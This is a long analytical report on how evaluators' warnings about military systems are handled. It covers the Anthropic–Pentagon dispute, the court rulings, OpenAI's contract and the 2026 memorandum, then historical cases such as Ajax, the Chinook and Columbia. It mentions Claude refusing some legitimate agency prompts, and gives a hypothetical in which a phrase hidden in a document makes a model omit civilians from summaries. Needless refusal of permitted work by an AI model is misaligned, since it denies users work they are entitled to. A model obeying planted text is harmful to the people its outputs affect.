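Suppose a company's evaluators find that its model invents a detail in one in 500 summaries of long documents. An office worker who needs ten summaries a week may never notice. An intelligence headquarters that produces 2,000 a day would get about four false details, and one might concern who lives in a building. The headquarters may not know the error rate, and the company doesn't know how the headquarters uses the model.

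The evaluators can tell their managers, who can write to the programme office, but nobody there has to reply. The company may not know which office to warn. The military used Anthropic's model, Claude, through other companies' platforms, and some defence contractors built it into their own products, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The military version recorded risk scores for users' prompts, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores.

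Suppose a military tester finds that the same model invents a detail in one out of every 50 summaries of intercepted radio conversations. The programme office can ask the company for a fix, but the company doesn't have to respond unless its contract requires it to. Its engineers will want to see the transcripts, but these are classified, so only staff with security clearances can read them. If the engineers retrain the model, the tester has to start again on the new version.

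Companies often have a commercial reason to respond anyway. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix the problem, and the California court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. The Pentagon later used the refusals as evidence against Anthropic.

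### Did the Pentagon's contracts require independent testing?

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. It was one of four awards to makers of "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose models. Nothing public shows that the awards required an independent test of the models before military use.

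The government had also vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret work, and had certified Claude for use with sensitive unclassified data. These checks assess whether a company can keep secrets and whether its cloud service is secure, but not how often the model makes errors such as misreading a radio transcript.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, criticised the four awards in comments to DefenseScoop. She said testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than the awards had allowed. She judged from public information and test results that the models would probably fall short of the usual defence thresholds for critical work. She accepted that research projects and experiments might not need such tests, but the Pentagon had announced these awards as a way to address "critical national security challenges".

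Khlaaf's demand for an independent assessment is hard to dismiss, because the Pentagon's manual on operational testing of AI didn't yet cover generative models. However, awarding a contract quickly doesn't prove that anyone skipped a test, since testing can come after the award. Khlaaf also relied on public results, and a model may do better or worse on a particular military task.

Khlaaf also pointed to Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which had recently praised Hitler. She attributed this to a change xAI's staff had made to the model's standing instructions. A model's behaviour could therefore change after a tester had approved it, even if nobody had retrained it.

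### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic's contract terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either limit.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered similar wording to be added to every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

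Anthropic objected to autonomous warfare on technical grounds, as a test engineer might. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude couldn't yet do the job reliably, and that the proposed limits came from knowledge of the model's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". The company's objection to mass surveillance was partly technical, because Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and partly a political judgement that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI makes possible.

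The Pentagon responded to these objections. Amodei and Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract wording for three months. Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February and called their concerns "understandable", according to an account that the Pentagon didn't dispute. But he added that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. His reply made clear that the Pentagon would decide, but it didn't explain why the Pentagon thought Claude was reliable enough.

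Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would either declare it a supply chain risk, shutting it out of defence work, or use emergency powers to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. That day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

The Pentagon argued that a supplier shouldn't be able to restrict lawful operations, and that people could die if a model refused an instruction during one. Anthropic replied that it accepted the military's right to make military decisions, had never objected to a particular operation, and would help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon's account differs on whether Anthropic had objected to an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority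 Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary of the later appeal, refers to evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. It won in California and lost in Washington. The table draws on the California order and on two legal analyses, Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

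| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | Washington appeals court, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Anthropic's influence over the model | No access once it is deployed | Enough, through training and possible updates |
| Reason for the Pentagon's action | Retaliation for public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
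| Procedure the Pentagon skipped | Harmful to Anthropic | Harmless |
| Result | Court blocks the designation permanently | Designation stands |

The government first argued that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door after delivery, but dropped that claim. The majority of the Washington court still thought it reasonable to fear that the model's training might make it refuse a task at a bad moment. The third judge dissented and, according to Steptoe, thought the law required malicious intent.

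Refusals are a real hazard, and testers can measure them. They could count how many of 10,000 realistic requests a model refuses. If it refused none, the calculation used earlier for error-free trials would put the true refusal rate for similar requests below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. The Pentagon would have learned more about the danger to its operations from a figure like that than from the trouble at a health agency using a different version of the model.

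The D.C. Circuit's ruling could discourage evaluators inside AI companies. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the ruling may let the government exclude other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with military needs. Managers now have a commercial reason to ignore an evaluator who advises that a model should refuse to choose human targets. Neither court had to decide whether Claude was fit to run an autonomous weapon.

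On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse thought the full court would probably take the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts, although Mondaq notes that contractors must remove it only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

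### Can OpenAI's staff stop a military use?

OpenAI reached its own deal on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes parts of the contract. The Pentagon may use the models for "all lawful purposes", but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law or policy requires human control. OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the software that screens a model's inputs and outputs. The models run only in the cloud, and OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the government.

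OpenAI also promises to keep cleared safety researchers "in the loop", but explains only that they will help to improve the systems over time. The published terms neither let researchers halt a use nor require the Pentagon to answer their objections. A researcher could ask OpenAI to make the screening software block certain requests, which might stop a use in practice. OpenAI could also end the contract if the Pentagon broke its terms, but the company would make that decision, not the researchers, and only after the breach.

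Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that satisfy its rules, so the limit on weapons is weaker than it looks. OpenAI relies on the cloud as a second barrier, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need to carry the model on board. This argument is reasonable for a drone whose radio link the enemy can jam, but less convincing for software at a headquarters that chooses targets and sends them to conventional weapons.

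OpenAI's contract is firmer on testing. It cites the January 2023 directive by date and requires rigorous testing in realistic conditions before the military uses the AI in any autonomous or semi-autonomous system. OpenAI maintains that later policy changes can't loosen the contract's standards. The quoted wording doesn't require the testers to be independent of the programme office.

OpenAI claims that its agreement has more safeguards than Anthropic's did, but a State Department official, Jeremy Lewin, described the terms that OpenAI and xAI accepted as the same compromise that Anthropic had rejected, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. Only the full contracts could show which account is right. The Pentagon also planned a working group with AI companies and cloud providers, where company evaluators might learn whom to contact with concerns.

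### What the June 2026 memorandum requires of companies

NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum that ordered the update to Directive 3000.09, also requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. A company also can't materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum doesn't make clear whether approval would also allow a company to switch a system off, but the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) suggests that it would.

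Suppose a company's evaluators discover that a phrase hidden in a document makes their model leave civilians out of its summaries. The company could withdraw its civilian product the same day, but it would need permission to withdraw the military version, or even to repair it if the repair counted as a material change. The memorandum doesn't name the official who would decide, set a deadline for the decision, or require reasons for a refusal.

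It also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with its policies. This applies to subcontractors too. An agency may waive the requirement for up to a year, for example for testing or an urgent operation, but must report the waiver to two of the President's assistants within 30 days.

In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz both connect these terms to the Anthropic dispute. But the ban on off-switches wouldn't have covered Anthropic's two limits, which were only written terms and gave it no power to disable anything. The termination clause might have covered them, because the policies it enforces include making the best models widely available without delay. A company that kept asking for limits on use could violate that policy.

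The memorandum requires rigorous testing for security and reliability. Its definition of robustness covers performance outside the intended operating conditions, so a tester could cite it when a programme office wants to test only the easy cases. It also calls for a national security test range for AI, if Congress provides the money. Vinh Nguyen, a former responsible AI chief at the National Security Agency, notes that the Biden administration had sent frontier models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing, and that the new approach brings the work in-house. The memorandum doesn't require the in-house testers to be independent of the people who want the system. It also doesn't create rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a tester or company couldn't sue an agency that skipped the tests.

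### Command authority and the loss of a check

Unlike a software supplier, a military commander answers to an elected government. Joel Thayer makes a version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then can't be sure the system will work when they need it. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon policy official, also thinks humans in the chain of command should be accountable for military AI, but questions whether this White House will put the principle into practice.

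The opposing argument is that the company may be the only party that understands a new fault. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* points out that a company can no longer withdraw a deployed model on its own. The testing office has shrunk and contractual limits are disappearing, so most of the people left to object work for the department that wants to use the model.

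Thayer is right about the off-switch. A company that can't see how a unit is using its model is badly placed to judge whether shutting it down would save lives or cost them, and an enemy might find a way to use the same switch. But the military could keep sole power to interrupt an operation and still have to answer the company. A contract could name an official who must reply in writing, within a few days, to any warning of a serious fault. It could also require the company to reply on the same terms when a military tester reports a serious fault.

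Nguyen wants Congress to write the memorandum's main elements into law and fund independent evaluation. In his view, the Anthropic dispute left open whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress may set limits on military AI.

### Does the White House accord cover military use?

The voluntary accord that Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026 neither includes nor excludes military use. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed, as did OpenAI's president. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check that monitoring, and bring in an outside auditor or evaluator. A board committee at each company receives the auditor's reports and must make sure the problems are fixed.

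The accord's commitments cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The auditor assesses whether the company's own controls work. An audit could help the military indirectly by finding a fault in a model before the Pentagon buys it, but it wouldn't show whether the model can summarise radio intercepts. The accord also doesn't give auditors access to classified systems or provide for sharing their findings with military testers.

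The accord's duty to fix problems goes further than the Pentagon's rules on risk acceptance, but the accord isn't legally enforceable. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets no common testing method and appoints no auditor. It also doesn't bind some of the companies that supply models to the military. Executives from Microsoft and Palantir, which builds software for the armed forces, attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

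## What happened when test scientists objected?

Testers or scientists found a danger in the Bradley armoured vehicle, the Chinook Mk 2 helicopter, the Patriot missile system and the British Army's Ajax vehicle, and all four programmes went ahead with the problem unresolved. None of the four used machine learning, although the Chinook objection was about software and Patriot classified targets automatically.

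### The Bradley: should testers fire at random?

In the mid-1980s Colonel James Burton, an Air Force officer, monitored tests of the Bradley, a vehicle that carries American infantry into battle, for the Pentagon's live-fire programme. Stars and Stripes (1986) reported that he told Congress the Army had chosen which spots to hit and had used rail-guided weapons to hit them. Burton thought those tests were acceptable, but he also wanted the Army to fire at the Bradley in simulated combat conditions.

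An Army spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel Craig MacNab, said, "We already know that if we fire at it randomly it will blow up." His argument makes some sense. Engineers learn a lot from a shot at a chosen part, because they know what they are testing, and very little from repeated ammunition explosions. But aimed shots can't show how often a hit in battle would set off the ammunition. The testers decide how many shots land near it, so the share of vehicles that survive depends partly on their choices.

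GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1986), written at the request of Congress, largely supported Burton. It found that the Army had set test conditions that influenced the outcome, and that the Army's report gave no figures for expected casualties or for hits that would destroy the vehicle. But GAO recommended combining live-fire results with the Army's computer models instead of relying on live fire alone, and using enough up-to-date stand-ins for enemy weapons to answer the questions about the Bradley's vulnerability. The Pentagon included such an evaluation in its later test report. Congress had made the department respond with evidence, but no Pentagon rule seems to have required it to do so when Burton objected.

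Production continued during the dispute. The Army began a second phase of live-fire tests in March 1986, then suspended it because of a disagreement with the Pentagon, according to another GAO report, *Bradley Vehicle* (1986). GAO expected the Army to have procured 5,000 of its planned 6,882 Bradleys, nearly three-quarters, by the time the tests ended in late 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986).

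Congress passed the live-fire testing law during this dispute, but the law didn't settle how much testing was enough. GAO's *Bradley Vehicle Test Plans* (1987) criticised the new plan for including too few rounds from some likely enemy weapons to produce statistically significant results. The operational tests would also leave out helicopters and enemy forces made up mainly of armoured vehicles.

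The tests improved the vehicle. The Army decided to restow the ammunition inside the Bradley because of the results, according to GAO's *Army's Modifications To Improve the Bradley Fighting Vehicle's Survivability, Reliability, and Performance* (1987). Other changes listed in GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1990) included extra armour, different fuel storage and a turret lining to protect the crew from flying debris. Burton had retired by then, and he later gave his account in a memoir, *The Pentagon Wars*.

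### The Chinook: software that nobody could check

The Chinook Mk 2 was an upgraded RAF transport helicopter in which software controlled the fuel supply to the engines. Boscombe Down, the Ministry of Defence's aircraft test centre, couldn't verify that the software was safe. An outside company checking the code found so many anomalies that it stopped before finishing. Boscombe Down told the ministry's procurement staff in writing that the software should be rewritten.

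The ministry held that software could be hard to check without being dangerous. The test centre could advise against using the helicopter but couldn't prevent it, and the RAF released the Mk 2 to service in November 1993 with limits on how crews could fly it. Boscombe Down kept raising concerns and suspended its own test flights of the Mk 2. Shortly afterwards, on 2 June 1994, a Chinook Mk 2 flew into a hillside on the Mull of Kintyre in Scotland, killing all 29 people on board.

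The cause of the crash is still disputed, so the crash doesn't prove that Boscombe Down was right. Investigators found no evidence that the engine software was responsible, but they had little evidence of any kind because the helicopter had no flight recorder and the hill was in cloud. Two senior RAF officers decided in 1995 that the pilots had been grossly negligent. The *Mull of Kintyre Review* (2011), led by the retired judge Lord Philip, concluded that the evidence didn't meet the very high standard of proof that RAF rules then required for such a finding against dead aircrew, but it didn't establish another cause. The ministry set the finding aside and apologised to the pilots' families.

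Boscombe Down objected that nobody had shown the software to be safe. This was true on the day of the release, whatever caused the crash. Even if the helicopter had flown for 30 years without an accident, through luck or because the software was better than it looked, the decision in 1993 would have rested on the same evidence. In 2025, relatives of the dead began legal action against the ministry after it refused to hold a public inquiry led by a judge.

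### Patriot: a fault that exercises had already shown

Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks objects by radar and classifies them automatically. As with the counter-drone gun in the earlier sections, the worst mistake it can make is to treat a friendly aircraft as a threat. It made this mistake twice during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down an RAF Tornado and killed both crew members. On 2 April Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

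The RAF's board of inquiry found that Patriot had classified the Tornado as an enemy missile that homes in on radars. The criteria for that class were too broad, and the aircraft's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed. The battery's crew had very little time to decide whether to fire.

There had been warnings of these problems before the war. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in a short 2005 summary of its inquiry that the identification system had performed poorly in many pre-war training exercises. Its members were puzzled that nobody had pushed hard enough for a lasting repair. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, wrote in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that operational tests had also shown the system misclassifying aircraft, that software upgrades hadn't fixed the problem, and that training hadn't prepared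 operators for it.

Patriot is the weakest of the four cases as evidence about dissent. Test results didn't lead to a repair, but it is unclear from these accounts which evaluator objected, who received the objection and whether anyone had to reply. The Army may have decided against a repair because a slower, more cautious Patriot would let real missiles through. That would have been a serious reason, but the operators still needed to know that the risk remained.

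### Ajax: seven years of warnings

Ajax is a family of 589 armoured vehicles, in six versions, that General Dynamics is making for the British Army. The best account of the warnings about it is the *Report of the Armoured Cavalry Programme (Ajax) Lessons Learned Review* (2023) by Clive Sheldon, a barrister appointed by the Defence Secretary. Sheldon read thousands of pages of documents and interviewed many of the people involved. He examined how people passed on warnings, but made no finding about what caused the vehicles' noise and vibration. General Dynamics maintains that the vehicles' performance was not the root cause.

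The main warnings were these:

| Date | Who gave the warning, and how | Who received it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2014 | Government scientists, in regular reports | The project team | The concern stayed open |
| December 2019 to February 2020 | The head of the Army's trials unit, in emails | The project team, Army programme staff and officers up to brigadier | He accepted new safety controls, and trials began in March |
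| January 2020 | Government scientists, in a formal letter | The project team's engineers | More meetings followed |
| May 2020 | A safety regulator's staff, in a report | Project and safety managers | The regulator withdrew the report the next day |
| August 2020 | Project staff, in a report on crews' injuries | The head of the project's vehicle team | He waited for medical experts' results |
| June 2021 | The head of the trials unit, in a draft brief listing 167 incidents | The major general above him in the safety chain | All use stopped two days later, after a separate test report |

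The scientists worked for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), a government agency. The project team, part of the ministry's buying organisation, had engaged Dstl for technical advice. Dstl doubted whether the planned vibration tests were credible and whether the vehicles could meet legal vibration limits.

General Dynamics supplied a calculator of how long a crew could safely stay in a moving vehicle. Dstl warned that the calculator was based on inadequate trial data and might underestimate the crews' exposure. A small error would matter because, under the usual measure of daily exposure, the permitted time is inversely proportional to the square of the vibration. If the true vibration were 1.5 times the calculator's figure, a crew could safely ride for only 44% as long as the calculator allowed (1/1.5²). General Dynamics told Sheldon that Dstl wrongly believed certain data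 had not been collected.

In December 2019 General Dynamics and the project team signed a safety case for the first vehicles. It was 13 months late and on its 20th version. It stated that the evidence didn't yet fully show the design to be safe, and that 22 hazards needed limits on how crews used the vehicle. Because of the lack of evidence, Dstl didn't support even this qualified approval. Its staff asked their division head to consider withdrawing from the project, but he thought they would have more influence if they stayed. He told them to keep raising their concerns and to log all their advice.

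### Who had to answer the Ajax scientists?

Dstl's advice went to the project team, which didn't have to follow it. Sheldon found that the scientists weren't told enough about how the team was using their advice or why it was rejecting it. The project team's agreement with Dstl controlled who could see the scientists' reports, and they didn't routinely go to the programme's senior responsible owner, the Army officer accountable for the whole programme. That officer most needed independent advice, but depended on the project team for access to criticism of the team's own work.

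Members of the project team also complained to Sheldon that Dstl treated everything as a problem, ignored the contract and behaved as if it held a "red card". In January 2020 Dstl had 144 concerns open, 73 of them in its most serious category. The contract set no specific limits for noise and vibration beyond compliance with the law, so the team found it hard to hold General Dynamics to account. The first vehicles were for trials and training, not for war, and one witness compared the trial crews to test pilots.

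These are good reasons to ask the scientists for an order of priority and to let someone else make the final decision, but they don't explain why the team couldn't give the scientists its reasons. Dstl had also made its priorities on this subject fairly clear by writing a formal letter, which was unusual on the project. Sheldon thought Dstl's advice on noise and vibration was largely clear and practical, and that limited time and money had made it difficult or impossible for the team to follow in full.

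An earlier review by David King, the ministry's director of health and safety, was harsher on this point. King found in 2021 that the buying organisation hadn't accurately passed on to the Army what Dstl and other experts thought about the risk to crews, so trials continued when they should have stopped or paused. Sheldon, who quotes that finding, saw no misconduct by any individual and blamed the failures on how the organisations worked.

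The argument was also about who had to prove what. In September 2019 the Army's technical safety staff wrote that Ajax was "NOT DEMONSTRABLY SAFE", meaning that nobody had shown it to be safe, which is a weaker claim than that it was dangerous. Project staff treated crews' accounts as anecdotes and wanted measurements before they took the problem higher, and they said they needed the trials to get those measurements. The first trials then began without instruments on the vehicles, so nobody measured the vibration that soldiers were exposed to.

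### The report that lasted a day

By April 2020 the Army's safety staff and the Dstl scientists felt they were making no progress. The safety staff took their concerns to the regulator for military land systems, which is part of the Defence Safety Authority. On 6 May the regulator's staff sent out a report called "Serious Safety Concerns with Ajax". It listed 11 problems, with vibration first, and recommended a review, a safety audit and an immediate stop to the project until the results of both were known.

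The regulator's acting head withdrew the report within 24 hours. He said it hadn't gone through quality control, the evidence was insufficient and the project team hadn't had a chance to discuss it. Any of these could be a fair reason to correct a report, but the regulator never reissued it, partly because of a misunderstanding inside the Defence Safety Authority and partly because its staff thought they had got the parties talking. Sheldon believed the acting head had withdrawn it in good faith, and that the programme's high profile had made senior people in the Defence Safety Authority more cautious.

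The withdrawal did more damage than a critical reply would have. The senior responsible owner knew the report existed but probably never read it, because the regulator had already disowned it. In July an officer who had been in the job for a few weeks at most signed the safety case that let the vehicles go to an ordinary regiment for training. He told Sheldon he hadn't seen the report.

The leader of the project's vehicle team answered the report on the day it arrived, writing "you have my attention", and several meetings followed. But they covered many hazards at once, and Sheldon concluded that the most senior meeting, in June, probably didn't discuss injuries to crews at all.

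### Could the head of the trials unit stop the trials?

The lieutenant colonel in charge of the trials unit was also a duty holder, personally responsible for the safety of its trials. In February 2020 he wrote that he was being made to run an activity whose hazard nobody had measured. He compared the plan to the clean-up of the roof at Chernobyl, where workers were protected mainly by limiting their time there. Two weeks later, after the project team's experts had reassured him and shown him detailed controls, he said he was content.

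The next senior duty holder was the major general in charge of Army capabilities. The lieutenant colonel raised his concerns repeatedly with the project team, Army programme staff and his own superiors, but he didn't formally pass the risk up the chain until June 2021. His superiors assumed he would do so if the trials became too dangerous, while he assumed they were telling the major general, who remembered hearing only that some soldiers had "tingly feet".

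The lieutenant colonel's case weakens the argument for relying on duty holders to deal with evaluators' warnings. The rules made him responsible and gave him a way to pass on the risk, but using it would in effect have halted the Army's largest programme. Sheldon thought it unrealistic to expect an officer of that rank to do this without strong support from his seniors. The vehicles were also due in July 2020, a date that an earlier senior responsible owner had said was as fixed as the start of the Olympics.

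In August 2020 the Institute of Naval Medicine cut short tests because of concern about injuries. Further tests that autumn found that noise under the headsets limited some use of the vehicles to as little as five minutes. On 20 October a senior official told MPs that the ministry was "on the cusp of rolling out" the fleet. Less than three weeks later, the senior responsible owner banned driving the vehicles. Ministers first heard about the problem that same month.

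Trials resumed in March 2021 with new ear protection. Crews reported more injuries, and the lieutenant colonel compiled a list of 167 incidents of pain, harm or injury over the previous year. All occurred although the controls showed that the vehicles were within safe limits. He sent the list with his draft brief on 23 June. On 25 June, after another test report found excessive vibration in every crew position, the senior responsible owner stopped all use. General Dynamics disputed that report too.

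### What happened after Ajax stopped

Three of Sheldon's 24 recommendations would have helped the scientists directly. He recommended that Dstl's regular reports go to the senior responsible owner, and that Dstl have a formal route to senior officials when it believes a project is making a serious technical mistake by ignoring its advice. He also recommended that the project team and Dstl work more closely, which "could include" the team explaining how it is acting on the advice, or why it isn't. This last proposal comes close to a duty to answer, but "could include" leaves the explanation optional.

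In January 2023 the ministry's top civil servant told MPs that there was a workable solution to the noise and vibration. In November 2025 the ministry declared that the Army had its first usable Ajax force. Later that month it paused use of the vehicles after about 30 soldiers on an exercise reported symptoms linked to noise and vibration. These illnesses made it harder to believe that the scientists had been overcautious about the earlier problem, though they don't prove that the fault from 2020 had returned, since the vehicles and the protective equipment had changed.

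### What secrecy hides about AI

There is no well-known public case in which an evaluator objected to a military AI system, an official overruled the objection, and an inquiry later published what both had written. The dispute over Anthropic's Claude is similar in some ways, because the company gave technical reasons for refusing a military use. But that objection came from a chief executive negotiating a contract, who could refuse to sign it, an option a government tester usually doesn't have.

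The lack of a public case is weak evidence that such disputes don't happen. Dstl first warned about vibration on Ajax in 2014, but King's detailed account of how the ministry had handled the danger came out only in December 2021, after crews had reported injuries and the trials had stopped. Before that, even the senior responsible owner didn't routinely see the scientists' reports. An enemy could use details of an AI system's errors to fool it, which makes them more sensitive than details of a vehicle's noise. Officials therefore have a legitimate reason to keep an objection secret, but secrecy also protects them from embarrassment if the evaluator was right.

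The harm from an AI error may also be harder to trace. The Ajax crews knew their ears were ringing and could tell a doctor. If software labels a farm building as a missile store and an officer approves the strike, the victims may never learn that software was involved, and the officer may believe the intelligence was wrong. An investigator would need the footage, the software's recommendation and the exact version of the model. If the developers had since replaced the model and kept no copy, nobody could check whether a tester had warned about that error.

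### Why famous cases make evaluators look right

Inquiries rarely follow an objection that proved wrong, or one that a programme manager quietly accepted. Suppose officials overrule 200 objections, of which 20 concern a real danger, and five of those dangers cause accidents that lead to inquiries. Anyone who read only the inquiries would see the evaluators proved right all five times, although they were right in only one case in ten overall. That reader would also miss the 15 real dangers that caused no known accident, so published cases can understate how many good warnings officials overruled.

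GAO once identified 22 cases in which test reports on major weapons lacked the most current, complete or accurate data before production. In one, the Army's report on a rocket launcher didn't adequately explain the significance of a problem with its ammunition trailer. The count suggests poor reporting wasn't confined to a few notorious weapons. But without the number of good reports, it doesn't show how common bad ones were, and it doesn't show how often evaluators had objected to them.

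Ajax has the same problem on a smaller scale. Noise and vibration were two of many subjects on Dstl's list, and people remember them because crews reported injuries. Some of the other concerns may have been just as serious, and others as trivial as the project team thought. The ministry could find out by following up all 144 concerns open in January 2020 and recording which needed a repair, which turned out not to matter and which nobody resolved. The results would be a better guide to how far a project should trust its scientists than another inquiry into a warning that came true.

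## How does a chain of review weaken an objection?

A sound objection can weaken on its way to a senior official even if nobody sets out to suppress it. One person shortens it, the next rates it as less serious, and both may have sensible reasons. The official may then see an objection that looks minor, or never receive it.

The A-12 stealth bomber is an unusually well-documented example, although the warnings were about cost and schedule rather than safety. The US Navy ordered the aircraft in 1988, and the Pentagon cancelled it in January 1991 because it was late, overweight and over budget. A Navy lawyer, Chester Beach, led an inquiry into why the warnings hadn't reached the most senior officials. His team interviewed 60 people and collected about 9,000 documents. *The A-12 Stealth Bomber* (2013), a teaching case from IMA, an association of management accountants, draws heavily on his report.

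### Summaries that leave out the doubt

The A-12 contract had a ceiling of $4.8 billion. Debbie D'Angelo, the programme's lead cost analyst, calculated a range of estimates for the final cost, but her office's policy was to put only the lowest in the official report. That estimate was based on the contractors' average performance since the project began, which makes it too optimistic when performance is getting worse. In July 1989 she warned the programme manager, Captain Lawrence Elberfeld, that the cost would pass $5 billion. His report the next month still put the cost at about $4.4 billion.

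D'Angelo's supervisor told the inquiry that the practice gave the manager "maximum flexibility in representing his program". Elberfeld said he had other information that led him to expect an improvement. He may well have believed it, but his readers saw only his figure, so they couldn't weigh his optimism against D'Angelo's range.

When someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on only the conclusion, the next reader can't tell how doubtful it was. James March and Herbert Simon called this "uncertainty absorption" in their 1958 book *Organizations*. Some of it is unavoidable, since a general can't read the raw data from every trial. But the counter-drone gun's 1,000 clean trials were compatible with a medium, serious or high risk, and a slide marked "medium" hides the other two. "Probably medium, but the tests can't rule out high" would fit on the same slide.

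People can also leave out doubts without meaning to. Manis, Cornell and Moore (1974) describe an experiment from 1958 in which people read arguments for and against lowering the voting age. They were told that the arguments would help them write a speech for a contest whose sponsor appeared to favour one side or the other. A week later, they remembered more of the points that their expected audience would like. Similarly, an officer who reads a balanced test report before briefing a general who wants the weapon could remember the favourable results best.

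### A lower grade or a milder label

The most serious flaws in the F-35 fighter are classed as "Category 1", and include those that could kill someone, destroy the aircraft or keep it from its main missions, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five F-35 issues have been downgraded but they remain unsolved* (2020). In June 2018 a review board moved 19 flaws from Category 1 to Category 2, including 10 that nobody had a plan to correct. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group and longstanding critic of the aircraft, took these figures from minutes it obtained and published them in *F-35 Program Cutting Corners to Complete Development*.

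The category mattered because the Pentagon wanted to begin full-rate production. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2018) recommended that it resolve the critical deficiencies first, and downgrading a deficiency is a quick way to take it off that list. POGO's account, republished by The National Interest as *The F-35 Has 966 "Still-Unresolved Design Flaws"*, reported that only three of the operational testers attended the board's meeting. POGO's sources said the 11 members from another test team effectively worked for the programme office.

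Downgrading a flaw is sometimes justified. The programme later downgraded five more after putting stopgap fixes in place, and a workaround does make a pilot safer. But under MIL-STD-882, a lower grade can also allow an official closer to the programme to sign off on the risk, so the people who propose the new grade may be choosing who will judge it.

Reclassifying a concern can also remove the duty to answer it. In October 2002 a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Atlantis during launch and hit the ring joining a booster to the tank. NASA's photo analysts wanted managers to class this as an "In-Flight Anomaly", which would have required a named part of NASA to solve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. Managers instead assigned an "action" to find the cause, with a reply due after the next scheduled launch.

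When foam broke off the space shuttle's fuel tank in October 2002, NASA did not class the loss as an anomaly, as it had every earlier loss that it noticed from that part of the tank. Under the new label, engineers kept working on the foam, but NASA could fly again before they had an answer. Two flights later, foam from the same part of the tank punctured the wing of the shuttle Columbia, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) counted the decision to keep flying after the October incident among those most directly linked to the accident.

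The Columbia case is also an example of late consultation. An expert's reply has much less influence after the launch, or after the army has bought most of the vehicles, because accepting the objection then means admitting a mistake and paying to undo it. The army was due to have bought most of its Bradleys by the time the tests ended.

### What reviewers see, and who has to prove what

A programme office can weaken an independent review by controlling what information the reviewer receives. In December 1989 the Secretary of Defense, Dick Cheney, ordered a review of four aircraft programmes, including the A-12. Jo Ann Vines, an analyst from the Pentagon's cost group, came to collect the figures, and D'Angelo had instructions to give her only the official ones. When Vines asked whether other estimates existed, D'Angelo said yes but didn't offer them, and Vines didn't ask to see them. An outside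 reviewer of an AI system could be in the same position if the programme office supplied the average error rate but not the results for each kind of weather.

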